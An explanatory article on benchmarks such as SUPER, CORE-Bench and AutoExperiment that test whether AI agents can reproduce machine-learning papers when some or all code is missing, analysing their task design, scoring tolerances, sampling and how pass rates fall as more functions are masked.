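# Benchmarks that test whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning papers when some or all of the code is missing

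## From running a paper's code to rewriting it

In a paper-reproduction benchmark, an AI system gets a published research paper, along with all, some or none of its code, and has to obtain the paper's results. A system that did this reliably would help authors check their work before publication and help journal editors check submissions. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue in *CORE-Bench* that AI systems must be able to reproduce existing results before they can automate research.

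A machine-learning paper typically describes a method, such as a new way of training a model, and gives a table of numbers showing how well it worked. The numbers come from code, which many authors publish as a repository, a folder of files usually hosted on the website GitHub. The repository contains programs that load the data, define the model, train it and measure its performance. It also contains configuration files with settings such as the number of training steps, a list of the software libraries the programs need, and a README, a text file with instructions. The data and the trained model may be in the repository, be elsewhere on the web, or not be published at all.

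Having a paper's code does not guarantee that it will run. Authors forget to note which version of a library they used, and old libraries stop working on new machines. Siegel and colleagues reviewed the 2022 round of a challenge in which independent researchers try to reproduce machine-learning papers. Of 28 papers that came with code and data, only 18 were completely reproducible.

### Agents, harnesses and repeated attempts

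A language model on its own only produces text. To work on a repository, it needs a harness (some researchers call it a scaffold), a program that carries out the model's tool calls, such as opening a file or running a command, and returns the results so the model can use them in its next step. A model working in steps like this is called an agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, notes that a test of an agent evaluates the model and the harness together.

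Language models also vary from one run to the next, so researchers often allow several attempts and report Pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. The gap between Pass@1 and Pass@5 depends on how an agent's successes are spread across tasks. If an agent succeeds in 20% of its attempts because it always solves the same fifth of the tasks and only those, its Pass@5 is still 20%. If it instead has an independent 20% chance of success on each attempt at every task, its Pass@5 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A high Pass@k is evidence that an agent can find a solution, but not that it can do so reliably.

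### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means obtaining a paper's results by running the authors' own code, while replication means obtaining them by writing new code from the paper's text. Rougier, Hinsen and colleagues (2017) make the same distinction in *Sustainable computational science*, and add that a replication's results only have to be "similar enough to be considered equivalent". How similar that is depends on the computation, and they leave the judgment to experts in the field.

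Replication can be a lot of work. Rougier and a collaborator once needed a published neuroscience model whose description was incomplete and partly wrong. They got the original program, 6,000 lines of Delphi, but could not compile it. The replacement took three months to write and was 250 lines of Python.

Rewriting a paper's code is also a stronger check than rerunning it. Rerunning the code will repeat any bug in it, whereas two independently written programs that agree are unlikely to share a serious mistake. But if the two programs disagree, Rougier and colleagues note, it can be very hard to find out why without the original code.

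Some sources use "reproduce" and "replicate" the other way round. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, found different groups using them "in utter contradiction with each other". The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a computing society that awards badges to papers whose results have held up, has used both conventions. Under the old badge rules in ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), "Results Replicated" meant that another team had obtained the results partly with the authors' materials, and "Results Reproduced" meant that the team had done so without them. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two for badges from mid-May 2020 onward, to match usage in other sciences. The current ACM definitions therefore agree with the ones above, but a computing paper from 2019 may well not. The archived page of old rules is also inconsistent,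 because its glossary follows the new convention and its badge descriptions follow the old one. Many machine-learning researchers say "reproduce" even when the authors released no code.

### From all of the code to none

A benchmark task can fall anywhere between running all of a paper's code and writing all of it. In an invented example, researchers propose a new loss function, the formula that measures how wrong a model's predictions are during training. They use it to train a model that sorts photographs, and they report 91% accuracy. A benchmark builder could turn their paper into any of the following tasks.

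| What the agent starts with | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| All the code, plus the output of a finished run | Find the accuracy in the output files |
| All the code | Install the libraries, work out which script to run, run it and report the accuracy |
| All the code except one function | Write the function that computes the new loss, following the paper's equation, then run the experiment |
| All the code except several functions | Write the loss, the cropping of the photographs and the accuracy calculation, and get all of them right |
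| A working photo sorter without the new idea | Decide where the new loss belongs, write it and connect it to the rest |
| The paper, while the authors' code stays hidden | Write the whole project |
| The paper, with no authors' code anywhere | Write the whole project, with only the published numbers to compare against |

PaperBench, in which agents replicate 20 papers from a 2024 conference, belongs in the second-to-last row of the table. Benchmarks less often include papers of the kind in the last row, but *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) has some. Two benchmarks from 2024 cover the top of the table.

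### SUPER: getting other people's code to run

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built *SUPER* (2024) from little-used repositories. The median one had 14 stars, GitHub's rough measure of popularity, compared with thousands for repositories in similar tests. Such code tends to have little documentation. In one task, the agent has to train a model with a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) and evaluate it on a dataset the repository wasn't set up for. To do this, it must install the libraries, change the data-loading code, fix an incompatible library version, run the training script and report the final numbers.

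There are 45 such tasks, each with a solution by a hired expert. To keep costs down, the researchers shortened the experiments to run in at most ten minutes without a graphics processor, for instance by loading only the first ten examples of a dataset. The scorer compares the agent's numbers with the expert's, allowing an error of 0.01. Many of the tasks involve much the same work as a reproduction but aren't strictly reproductions, since the target number comes from the expert's shortened and often modified run and appears nowhere in the paper.

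The best agent, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 16.3%. It scored 46.1% on 152 smaller problems that the researchers made by cutting a piece out of an expert's solution. They call this "masking", a term that could lead readers to confuse *SUPER* with AutoExperiment, which is described at the end of this section. *SUPER* removes part of the expert's work on the repository, such as the lines that resolve a library conflict, and leaves the paper's own code whole.

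The breakdown of those smaller problems has stayed relevant longer than the scores. Agents solved 73% of the problems about making code run without a graphics processor, 54% of those about library dependencies, and 27% of those about setting up data. According to the researchers, agents did well where a specific error message pointed to the trouble and badly where they had to read through the repository to see how it worked. Agents often skipped the reading and made up script options. This is a bad sign for replication, because a faulty function may run without any error message and give the wrong number.

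### CORE-Bench, from 21% to saturation

Siegel and colleagues at Princeton built CORE-Bench from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science. The papers came from CodeOcean, a website where authors publish "capsules" that bundle code, data and the software environment. The team started with 5,090 capsules and kept only those that met ten conditions, including that the code finish within 45 minutes, give nearly the same results each time, and run on the team's own machines.

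Each paper comes with questions about the output of its code, such as the test accuracy of a neural network after the tenth round of training. An agent passes only if it answers every question about a paper correctly. Where results vary by chance, the answer has to fall within a range that the benchmark team calculated from three runs of its own.

Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty. At the easy level, the agent gets the output of a finished run and only has to find the answers in it. At the medium level, it gets a Dockerfile (a script that rebuilds the software environment) and instructions for using it. At the hard level, it gets the code, the data and the README, and has to install everything and find the right command. GPT-4o, in a harness called CORE-Agent that the team had adapted to the benchmark, solved 60%, 58% and 21% of the tasks at the three levels. Nearly all of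 the drop came at the hard level, where agents no longer had the Dockerfile and would try to install the same library again and again until they reached their spending limit.

Those scores are now out of date. A year later, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) still reported only 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26.7% for GPT-5 on the hard level, both in CORE-Agent. On the Princeton team's leaderboard, the page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists that model at 42.2% in CORE-Agent, while the page *Claude Code* lists it at 77.8% in Anthropic's own coding harness. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had submitted the Claude Code version, and its score rose further after the team corrected grading errors by hand. On December 3, 2025, Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's creators, announced the outcome in a post titled *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

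Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then examined the agents' logs to see how they had achieved their high scores. In the 45 hard tasks they found 15 errors, including wrong reference answers and unsolvable tasks. They also found 20 tasks with shortcuts, such as an answer that an agent could read from a file already in the capsule without running anything. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose either problem. The team repaired or removed the faulty tasks and added ten new ones, for a total of 39. Scores stayed high, with one agent solving all 39 and several others solving 38, so Salunkhe and colleagues have good grounds for calling this kind of test effectively saturated.

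The harness still made a large difference. CORE-Agent produced both the best score on the corrected tasks, 100% with Claude Opus 4.6, and the worst, 51% with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 at the same setting reached 95% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness, so a low score in one harness is weak evidence about the model.

Saturation of CORE-Bench may not generalise to papers as a whole. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises the benchmark for a selection bias toward projects already known to be reproducible. Siegel and colleagues chose such papers deliberately because they wanted to measure whether agents can rerun code, not whether published results are right. That choice is reasonable, but it excludes messier repositories.

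Nadgir and colleagues did not limit themselves to papers known to be reproducible. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, with and without an agent. They did not know beforehand whether the machine-learning papers would reproduce, and they deliberately included two social science papers that an earlier assessment had rated as less than perfectly reproducible. Working alone took about twice as long as working with an agent, and the agent needed no help in 19 of its 25 sessions. However, they had no independent check that the results were correct. Salunkhe and colleagues did check, but they tested different models, most of them open-weight, and every model failed on most papers even when the authors had released everything.

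### What a fixed amount of code cannot show

In the CORE-Bench logs, when a paper's code broke, agents sometimes repaired it and sometimes wrote their own version instead. Nadgir and colleagues report a success rate of 95% for repairs and 68% for rewrites. The gap is just as wide, 96% against 68%, on the 26 tasks where both happened, which suggests it is not simply a result of agents rewriting code on harder tasks.

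So writing the code looks harder than running it, even when the agent can consult the original. None of these benchmarks can show how much harder the task gets as more of the code goes missing. CORE-Bench provides the complete code at all three of its levels, which differ only in how much help the agent gets with running it. In PaperBench, the agent never gets any of the code. Comparing scores between the two does not help much, because the papers and the scoring also differ.

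*From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, introduces a benchmark called AutoExperiment. It takes working repositories and replaces the bodies of one to five functions with errors, leaving each function's name and description in place. The agent has to write the missing code from the paper and then run the experiment. Because the papers and scoring stay the same as the number of missing functions increases, a drop in success can be attributed to the missing code.

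## Choosing the papers and the functions to remove

Kim and colleagues built AutoExperiment from four papers. Each paper had to have code that ran correctly, a replication in the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, good documentation, and a clear match between the method in the text and the functions in the code.

### What the requirements buy and what they exclude

If a paper's original code doesn't work, an agent can write every missing function correctly and still fail. Starting from working code prevents this and gives the scorer a correct output to compare with the agent's. But it also excludes a lot of published research, as Siegel and colleagues' review of challenge papers showed.

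If independent researchers in the challenge confirm a paper's main claims, it is less likely that the results depended on some peculiarity of the authors' own computers. But participants often have little computing power, which favours papers with experiments that need little of it. *Reproducibility Study of "ITI-GEN"* (Gallo Fernández, Matișan and colleagues, 2024) used at most 20 hours of GPU time on one of the four papers, and *On the Reproducibility of CartoonX* used about 38 hours on another. A paper about training a large language model from scratch would be very unlikely to qualify.

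Documentation matters because the agent has to fit its function into code it didn't write. Agents struggled to do this in SUPER's sparsely documented repositories. When a repository is well documented, a failure is more likely to reflect trouble with the method itself. The drawback is that AutoExperiment's repositories are tidier than most research code.

The match between text and code matters because an agent can write a function from the paper only if the paper describes what the function does. Research code often contains steps that the paper leaves out, such as a rule for discarding bad data, and an agent asked to rewrite one would have to guess. Papers with many such gaps are also among the hardest to replicate in practice, so AutoExperiment probably makes replication look easier than it is.

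### The four papers

- ITI-GEN (23 functions) is a method for getting image generators to produce a more even mix of people. From reference photographs, it learns additions to a prompt such as "a headshot of a person", with one addition for each category, such as men and women.
- Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, train image classifiers to base their decisions on the object in the picture and not on its background, using boxes drawn around the objects (33 functions).
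- Kolek and colleagues (2022), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, introduce CartoonX, which explains a classifier's decision by reducing the image to a simplified, cartoon-like version of the parts that mattered (14 functions).
- Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation*, study whether recommender systems distribute exposure fairly, looking at groups of users as well as groups of items (15 functions).

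That makes 85 functions in total. The papers cover only a small part of machine learning. Three are about images, and none is about training language models. *LMR-BENCH*, which also masks functions, covers more papers, with 28 tasks from 23 papers on language modelling. But most of those papers supply only one task, so the benchmark can't measure how reproducing a paper gets harder as more of its functions are removed.

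### What the challenge teams had replicated

Challenge participants use the word "replication" loosely, for work that is mostly reproduction. Gallo Fernández and colleagues made two minor changes to the authors' code and wrote new code only to connect ITI-GEN to another image-generation tool. Sauter, Miletić and colleagues (2024), whose reproducibility study reuses the title of Rao and colleagues' paper, also took most of their code from the original authors and rewrote one set of experiments from the paper's description. The CartoonX team ran the authors' code to test one claim and wrote its own to test another.

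So a successful challenge report doesn't show that a reader could rebuild the code from the text, as an agent must in AutoExperiment. The CartoonX team's new code is better evidence, since most of the rewritten experiments gave the published results. But the team found some settings and details unclear in both the paper and the code. They resolved most of their questions by contacting the original authors, which an agent working on an AutoExperiment task can't do.

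The teams also didn't confirm everything. Hu, Ranum and colleagues, in *Reproducibility Study*, confirmed the central findings of the paper on recommender systems. Gallo Fernández and colleagues found that four of ITI-GEN's five main claims held, but that the method struggled as the number of attributes (gender, age, eyeglasses and so on) increased. Rao and colleagues had trained 480 guided models, but Sauter and colleagues had the resources to reproduce only 18. Sauter's team had to drop one group of results because Rao's team hadn't published certain threshold values, and another because training produced invalid numbers, even though it took only a single command to run. A paper can therefore meet all of AutoExperiment's requirements and still contain experiments that don't work, so anyone building such a benchmark has to check each experiment separately.

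Some experiments work but are still unsuitable for an automatic test. Gallo Fernández and colleagues measured how far ITI-GEN's images departed from an even split between people with and without a given attribute, where zero means exactly even. The original paper had reported 0.00045 for moustaches. Gallo Fernández's team got 0.28 when a model called CLIP sorted the images, but zero when they labelled the images by hand, because CLIP was bad at spotting moustaches. The experiment also required 8,320 images, which would take around six hours to generate at about 21 seconds for every eight. The instructions in Kim and colleagues' code repository list a 30-minute limit for an agent.

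### Masking a function

The error that Kim and colleagues put in place of a function's body is NotImplementedError, a standard Python error that stops the program. The function below is invented, but it would compute a real formula from ITI-GEN:

```python
def semantic_consistency_loss(new_prompts, original_prompt, threshold):
    """Penalise new prompts that have drifted too far
    in meaning from the original prompt."""
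    raise NotImplementedError
```

ITI-GEN's additions to a prompt are supposed to change who appears in the picture without changing what the prompt is about. During training, the program calculates the similarity s between each new prompt and the original. The penalty is λ − s if s is below a threshold λ, and zero otherwise. For every pair of categories, the program takes the largest penalty among their prompts, then adds these up. An agent would have to find this formula in the paper and turn it into a few lines of Python. If the agent's code averaged the penalties instead of taking the largest, it would still run, but it would train a different model.

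Because the function's name and description stay, the agent knows where its code belongs, what inputs the function receives and what it is for. The agent doesn't have to decide how to divide the method into functions, which is a large part of writing a project from scratch. Benchmarks that delete a paper's whole contribution leave more of that decision to the agent.

The real functions are longer than the one in the example, with an average of 26.3 lines and 15.9 calls to other functions. An agent therefore needs to know what those other functions do, what arguments they take and what they return. When several functions are missing at once, one may call another, and the agent then has to write both so that they work together, without the original code of either to guide it.

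Kim and colleagues mask only functions whose removal breaks the experiments. Without this rule, an agent could pass a task by leaving an unused function blank. However, the rule can still allow functions that don't affect the results. A masked function stops the program whenever the program calls it, so even a function that only prints progress messages would normally count as breaking the experiment. An agent could replace that function with one that does nothing and still get the right numbers. The requirement for a clear match with the paper should keep most such functions out, since papers seldom describe progress messages.

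### From 85 functions to 275,990 samples

A sample is one AutoExperiment task, meaning one particular set of n masked functions from one paper's code. With n = 1, there are 85 samples, one for each function. With n = 2, every pair of functions from the same paper is a possible sample. The number of ways to choose n functions out of m, written C(m, n), is m! / (n!(m − n)!). For ITI-GEN's 23 functions, that gives 23 × 22 / 2 = 253 pairs. Adding up the four papers gives

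C(23, 2) + C(33, 2) + C(14, 2) + C(15, 2) = 253 + 528 + 91 + 105 = 977.

The same calculation for larger n gives the following totals.

| Functions masked (n) | ITI-GEN | Rao and colleagues | Kolek and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | All samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 33 | 14 | 15 | 85 |
| 2 | 253 | 528 | 91 | 105 | 977 |
| 3 | 1,771 | 5,456 | 364 | 455 | 8,046 |
| 4 | 8,855 | 40,920 | 1,001 | 1,365 | 52,141 |
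| 5 | 33,649 | 237,336 | 2,002 | 3,003 | 275,990 |

Running an agent on all of these would be far too expensive, so Kim and colleagues drew samples at random and tested 94 at n = 2, 98 at n = 3, and 100 each at n = 4 and n = 5. At n = 5, that is about one in 2,760. Despite the small fraction, 100 random draws are enough to estimate the average success rate over the whole pool to within about ten percentage points.

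The mix of papers also changes with n, which is a more serious problem. The number of possible sets grows much faster for a paper with many functions than for a paper with few. Rao and colleagues' paper supplies 39% of the pool at n = 1, 54% at n = 2 and 86% at n = 5. If every sample in the pool was equally likely to be drawn, the 100 samples at n = 5 would include about 86 from that paper, 12 from ITI-GEN and one from each of the other two. Each of Rao and colleagues' functions would be missing in about 13 samples, while most of the functions in the two smallest papers would not be missing in any. The benchmark uses the same four papers at every n, but the large change in their weights makes it harder to interpret how success falls as n rises. Drawing an equal number of samples from each paper would have avoided this for n = 2 and above.

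### How far five functions are from a full replication

AutoExperiment's tasks fall far short of full replication, although Kim and colleagues' abstract describes their difficulty as "ranging from partial reproduction to full replication". Five functions of average length come to about 130 lines. Five functions are 36% of the maskable functions in Kolek and colleagues' code, 33% in Wu and colleagues', 22% in ITI-GEN's and 15% in Rao and colleagues'. The typical figure is 15%, since most of the pool at n = 5 comes from Rao and colleagues' paper. The share of the whole repository is even smaller, because it also contains configuration files and other code that Kim and colleagues never mask.

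The ICLR version of the abstract keeps the phrase about full replication, but as of April 2026 the instructions in the code repository still covered only one to five missing functions. In principle, more could be removed. Masking all 14 functions in Kolek and colleagues' code would remove roughly 370 lines, if the functions are of average length. But the agent would still have their names and descriptions, the file layout, the settings, the list of libraries and the command that runs the experiment, all of which somebody replicating the paper from its text would have to produce.

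The number of lines is also a poor guide to the amount of work. Rougier's rewrite of a neuroscience model took three months but came to only 250 lines, less than twice as many as an agent has to write at n = 5. However, the paper he worked from described the model badly, and AutoExperiment's requirements are meant to exclude papers like that.

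## Setting the task and scoring a run

For each sample, Kim and colleagues give the agent six things:

- the text of the paper, without its numerical results
- the repository, with n functions masked
- a software environment that already contains the necessary libraries
- the command that runs the experiments
- the names of the missing functions
- the format in which to report the results

Several of these inputs spare the agent work that other benchmarks require. On CORE-Bench's hard level, agents lost most of their points trying to install libraries. In AutoExperiment, whoever runs the benchmark can build the environment beforehand, from a list of libraries that Kim and colleagues supply for each repository. The agent doesn't have to work out which script to run either. For the paper by Rao and colleagues on guiding image classifiers, a run command might look like this one, which leaves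 out some options from the example in their README:

```
python train.py --dataset VOC2007 --total_epochs 50 --localization_loss_fn Energy
```

It trains a classifier on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), using a loss function called Energy.

Removing the numerical results stops the agent from copying its answers out of the paper, but it also removes a check that a human replicator would rely on. A researcher who gets 60% accuracy where the paper reports 91% knows there is a bug and looks for it. An agent in AutoExperiment can't make that comparison, so if its code runs without an error, it has little reason to suspect that the result is wrong.

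### Steps, minutes and dollars

The agent uses tools to read and edit files and run commands. It has at most 50 steps, 30 minutes and $1 of language-model use. Other researchers can raise these limits in Kim and colleagues' code, but scores obtained under different limits aren't directly comparable.

An agent can spend its $1 budget well before it reaches the 50-step limit. In one of the configurations that Kim and colleagues provide, the harness keeps the full history of the run and sends it to the model again at every step. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for) and a million input tokens cost $2.50. Fifty steps would then require 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens, or about $3.19, and the agent would reach the $1 limit during step 28. The paper's text would use up the budget faster, while discounts for repeated input would make it last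 longer. A dollar also buys fewer tokens from a more expensive model, so a low score for such a model may partly reflect its price.

The time limit mostly restricts which experiments the benchmark can use. An agent's first attempt often crashes, and the agent then needs time to fix the code and rerun the experiment. If the experiment took 20 minutes, the agent would get only one try.

### The 5% rule

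A run passes if every test experiment gives a result within 5% of what the reference code gives under the same command. If r is the reference code's result and a is the agent's, the condition is

|a − r| ≤ 0.05 × |r|

for every test experiment. One result outside the margin fails the whole run.

The reference result r comes from a fresh run of the authors' code, and it can be far from the number printed in the paper. A benchmark builder could therefore use even an experiment whose published numbers nobody can recover, such as the one that Sauter and colleagues dropped because the threshold values were missing. The builder would choose the missing values and use them in both the reference run and the agent's run.

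A pass shows only that the agent's code behaves like the original code on these experiments. If a masked function contained a bug, an agent that followed the paper correctly could fail, and one that happened to make the same mistake would pass. The rule also assumes that the agent's numbers came from running the experiment, which requires a separate check.

### Shortened experiments

Many of the test experiments are shortened versions of the ones in the paper. For PASCAL VOC, Rao and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier for 300 epochs, then for another 50 with guidance from bounding boxes. The training set has about 2,500 images, so the guided stage alone processes about 125,000 images, counting repeats. In the example run that Kim and colleagues publish, training lasts one epoch on ten images.

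Rao and colleagues used batches of 64 images, so ten images would fit into a single batch and the program would adjust the model only once. One adjustment is too few to expect a good classifier, and the result would bear no relation to any number in the paper. This doesn't matter for the comparison with the reference code, since the reference run is equally short. But a faulty function might barely change the result of so short a run, and so pass a test that it would fail at full length.

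Kim and colleagues compared the shortened tests with full experiments on 92 runs, 49 of them correct and 43 incorrect. They report recall (the share of correct runs that pass the shortened test) and precision (the share of passing runs that are correct). Unweighted recall was 0.949 and unweighted precision was 0.959. Their weighted figures are consistent with 47 of the 49 correct runs and 4 of the 43 incorrect runs passing.

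This is good agreement, but precision depends on how many of the runs are correct. About half were in this check, and on hard tasks the share could be much lower. If only 10 of 100 runs were correct and the shortened test made errors at the same rates, it would pass about 10 correct runs and 8 incorrect ones, so nearly half of the passes would be wrong. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many failures on hard tasks will be crashes and timeouts, which can't pass by luck. Four wrongly passed runs are also too few to estimate the error rate precisely. Still, a precision of 0.959 on a balanced set of runs doesn't carry over to tasks that agents rarely solve, so passes on those tasks would be worth rerunning at full length.

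### An example run: the missing RRR loss

In the run that Kim and colleagues publish in full, the missing function computes the RRR ("right for the right reasons") loss from Rao and colleagues' paper. This loss penalises a classifier for relying on the background. For example, a classifier might learn to recognise bicycles by the people often near them, and then miss a bicycle standing alone.

The loss starts from an attribution map, which gives each pixel a number for how much it contributed to the classifier's decision. A positive number means that the pixel counted in favour of the class (such as "bicycle"), and a negative number means that it counted against. Write Aᵢ for the attribution of pixel i, and let Mᵢ be 1 if the pixel lies inside a box around an object of that class and 0 if it lies outside. Rao and colleagues first divide every attribution by the largest absolute value in the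 map:

Âᵢ = Aᵢ / max |A|

so that all the values lie between −1 and 1. The loss is then

L = Σᵢ (1 − Mᵢ) Âᵢ²

The factor 1 − Mᵢ is zero inside the boxes, so only background pixels count. Squaring makes positive and negative attributions count equally. During training, the program multiplies this loss by a small weight, adds it to the ordinary classification loss, and adjusts the model to reduce the total.

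A four-pixel picture shows how the details matter. Suppose the attributions are 4, −2, 1 and 0, and only the first pixel is inside the box. Dividing by 4 gives 1, −0.5, 0.25 and 0, so the loss is 0.5² + 0.25² = 0.3125. The following variants are all easy to write by mistake, and none would cause an error message.

| Version of the function | Loss |
|---|---|
| As in the paper | 0.3125 |
| No normalisation | 5 |
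| Dividing by the sum of the absolute values | 0.102 |
| Dropping negative attributions | 0.0625 |
| Averaging over the pixels instead of adding them up | 0.078 |

The last two mistakes are especially easy to make because another loss in the same paper, L₁, uses only the positive attributions and averages over the pixels. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, averaging would make the RRR loss about 50,000 times smaller. The weights that Rao and colleagues chose for RRR are already between 0.000005 and 0.00005, so the guidance would have almost no effect.

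Using the formula in the paper, the agent wrote a first version of the function and ran the experiment, which crashed because the program tried to combine tensors (arrays of numbers) on two different devices. PyTorch, the machine-learning library that Rao and colleagues' code uses, can keep a tensor in the computer's main memory or on a graphics processor, and it stops with an error if a calculation mixes the two. This often happens when a new function creates a tensor, such as the mask M, without specifying where it should go. The agent fixed its code, ran the command again, and reported the results in the required format.

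The crash shows why agents benefit from being able to run their code. The function would have failed even if the formula had been right, for a reason unrelated to the paper. A specific error message pointed to the fault, as in the SUPER problems that agents handled best, but a wrong normalisation would have been much harder to notice.

### Five percent of a very small number

Kim and colleagues don't say whether this run passed. The first number the agent reported was about 0.00094. If the reference code had given exactly 0.00094, any value from 0.000893 to 0.000987 would have met the 5% rule. An agent that got the right number and rounded it to 0.001 would have failed, since 0.001 is 6.4% too high.

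When the reference code gives exactly 0, there is no margin, so an agent whose code gave 0.0001 would fail, although the difference would mean nothing in practice. Reference results of zero do occur, as in the hand-labelled check of ITI-GEN's moustache images.

SUPER's scorer has the opposite problem because it allows an absolute error of 0.01, which is stricter than AutoExperiment's rule for results above 0.2 and more lenient for results below 0.2. For a reference result of 0.00094, it would accept zero or a number ten times too large. Numerical software often adds a relative and an absolute tolerance together, so the relative part matters most for large numbers and the absolute part for numbers near zero. A benchmark builder could do the same, but would have to choose the absolute part separately for each measure, because 0.001 may be negligible for an accuracy but large for a loss.

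Very small test sets cause a related problem. If an experiment measures accuracy on ten images, scores can only be multiples of 0.1. When the reference code scores 0.8, the nearest other scores are 0.7 and 0.9, each 12.5% away, so a 5% margin requires exactly the same score.

### Random seeds and hardware

Training a model involves random choices, such as the order in which the program goes through the images. Programmers can make these choices repeatable with a random seed, a number that determines the whole sequence of random numbers, but only if the program uses that sequence in the same way each time. To save time, Rao and colleagues pick one class at random for each image that shows several, and apply the guidance only to that class. If the function that picks the class is missing, an agent could write a correct replacement that draws its random numbers in a different order and so picks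 different classes from the same seed. Such differences mostly average out over 125,000 images, but they may not over ten, and a correct function could then miss the margin.

Hardware can also change a result. According to PyTorch's documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026), results may differ between a CPU and a GPU "even when using identical seeds", and between versions of the library. One reason is that computers round each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. These differences start out tiny but can grow during training, which is one advantage of running a shortened experiment instead of a full one. Running the reference code and the agent's code on the same type of machine would also help.

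How much the variation matters depends on what an experiment measures. Rao and colleagues trained classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds on photographs in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land, then tested them on all four combinations of bird and background. With their Energy loss, average accuracy over four runs was 71.2% ± 0.1 on all the test photographs, but 56.1% ± 4.0 on those of waterbirds on land. The runs differed in their random seeds and in which images had boxes.

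A 5% margin around 71.2 is 3.6 points either way, far more than the variation between runs. Around 56.1 it is only 2.8 points. If the ± figures are standard deviations and the results follow a normal distribution, two runs of the same correct code would come within 5% of each other about 38% of the time. AutoExperiment probably doesn't include this, because the experiment's code was missing from the repository when Sauter and colleagues looked. But the example shows that one percentage margin can't suit every measure, even within one paper.

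CORE-Bench handles this better by setting its acceptable ranges from repeated runs, so noisier measures get wider ranges. Three runs give only a rough idea of the variation, but they take little compute when the experiments are short.

A 5% margin can also be too generous. Rao and colleagues report that guidance raised one type of model's F1 score, a measure of how accurately it labels images, by up to 1.4 percentage points. For an F1 score of around 70%, the margin is 3.5 points, so a function that switched the guidance off could pass a test based on F1 alone. It would be less likely to pass a test that also measured which parts of the image the model relies on. In the same comparison, the share of positive attribution inside the boxes rose by 7.2 points, and a 5% margin on a percentage can never exceed 5 points.

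### What an all-or-nothing score leaves out

Requiring every result to match rejects more faulty functions, but also more correct ones. Suppose correct code has a 95% chance of landing within the margin on each result, and the results vary independently. It will then pass a task with three results 86% of the time and a task with five 77% of the time. Papers with more test experiments would therefore look harder even if their missing code were no harder to write.

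The rule needs no human grader or language model to judge the code, and an agent gets no credit for a function that looks plausible but computes the wrong thing. It also leaves the agent free to write the function in its own way, whereas a line-by-line comparison with the original code would penalise a correct solution that looked different. Graders who use a rubric can give credit for parts of the work, but they have to decide what each part is worth.

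This pass rule gives very different failures the same score. An agent fails whether it writes none of the five functions correctly, writes four correctly, finishes all five but runs out of time during the experiment, or gets the right numbers but reports them in the wrong format. A benchmark builder could separate these cases without changing the pass rule by recording whether the code ran, which results matched, and whether each new function passes when the others are replaced with the original versions. The last check would be particularly useful at n = 5, where a run can fail because of one faulty function even though the other four are correct.

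## How success falls as more functions are removed

The best agent that Kim and colleagues tested passed 36.5% of the samples when one function was missing and 9.6% when two were missing. With five missing, most models' pass rates were close to zero.

These results date from early 2025. The newest model in Kim and colleagues' replication instructions is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and nobody appears to have published AutoExperiment scores for a later one. The absolute scores are therefore badly out of date. The pattern of decline as more functions are removed may still hold, depending on what caused it.

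### What independent errors would predict

The simplest explanation is that the agent has to get n functions right instead of one. If it gets each function right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n right with probability pⁿ. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, p is 0.365, so the predicted success rate for two functions is 0.365², or 13.3%.

| Model | One function missing | Two missing, predicted | Two missing, observed | 95% interval for the observed rate |
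|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 13.3% | 9.6% | 5.1–17.2% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 4.4–15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 5.1–17.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1% | 7.3% | 2.1% | 0.6–7.4% |

The intervals are wide because the counts are small. A score of 9.6% means nine of 94 samples passed, and GPT-4o-mini's 2.1% means two did. Every prediction falls inside its interval, though GPT-4o-mini's is barely inside.

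All four models did worse than predicted, with 28 passes in total instead of about 41, but the gap could be due to chance. The scores at n = 1 are also uncertain, since each comes from 85 samples. Allowing for that, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in seven. Even that estimate assumes the four models' results are independent. If they all worked on the same 94 pairs, an unusually hard sample would have lowered all four scores.

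The results fit independent errors, but they also fit moderate extra difficulty when two functions are missing at once. Kim and colleagues would have needed to run each model on roughly 600 pairs to reliably tell a true rate of 9.6% from one of 13.3%. This is possible but expensive, since the pool has 977 pairs.

There is good reason to expect some extra difficulty. Suppose one function in Rao and colleagues' code calculates the attribution map and another calculates the RRR loss from it. If only the loss function is missing, the agent can read the attribution function to see whether it already divides the map by its largest value. If both are missing, the agent has to decide where to put the division. Dividing in both functions is harmless, because the largest value is already 1 after the first division. But if neither function divides, the loss in the four-pixel example above is 16 times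 too large, and the program still runs.

However, an agent that understands the paper's method well enough to write one missing function is more likely to get the next one right. This pushes success on pairs above p², so a result close to p² could come from two opposite effects cancelling out.

### By five functions there is little left to measure

The scores near zero at n = 5 are weak evidence that agents can't handle several functions together, because independent errors would produce almost the same scores. If errors were independent, an agent at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's level would succeed on five functions 0.6% of the time, so it would fail all 100 samples about half the time. Even if interactions between functions made the task ten times harder, the scores would be too low to show it.

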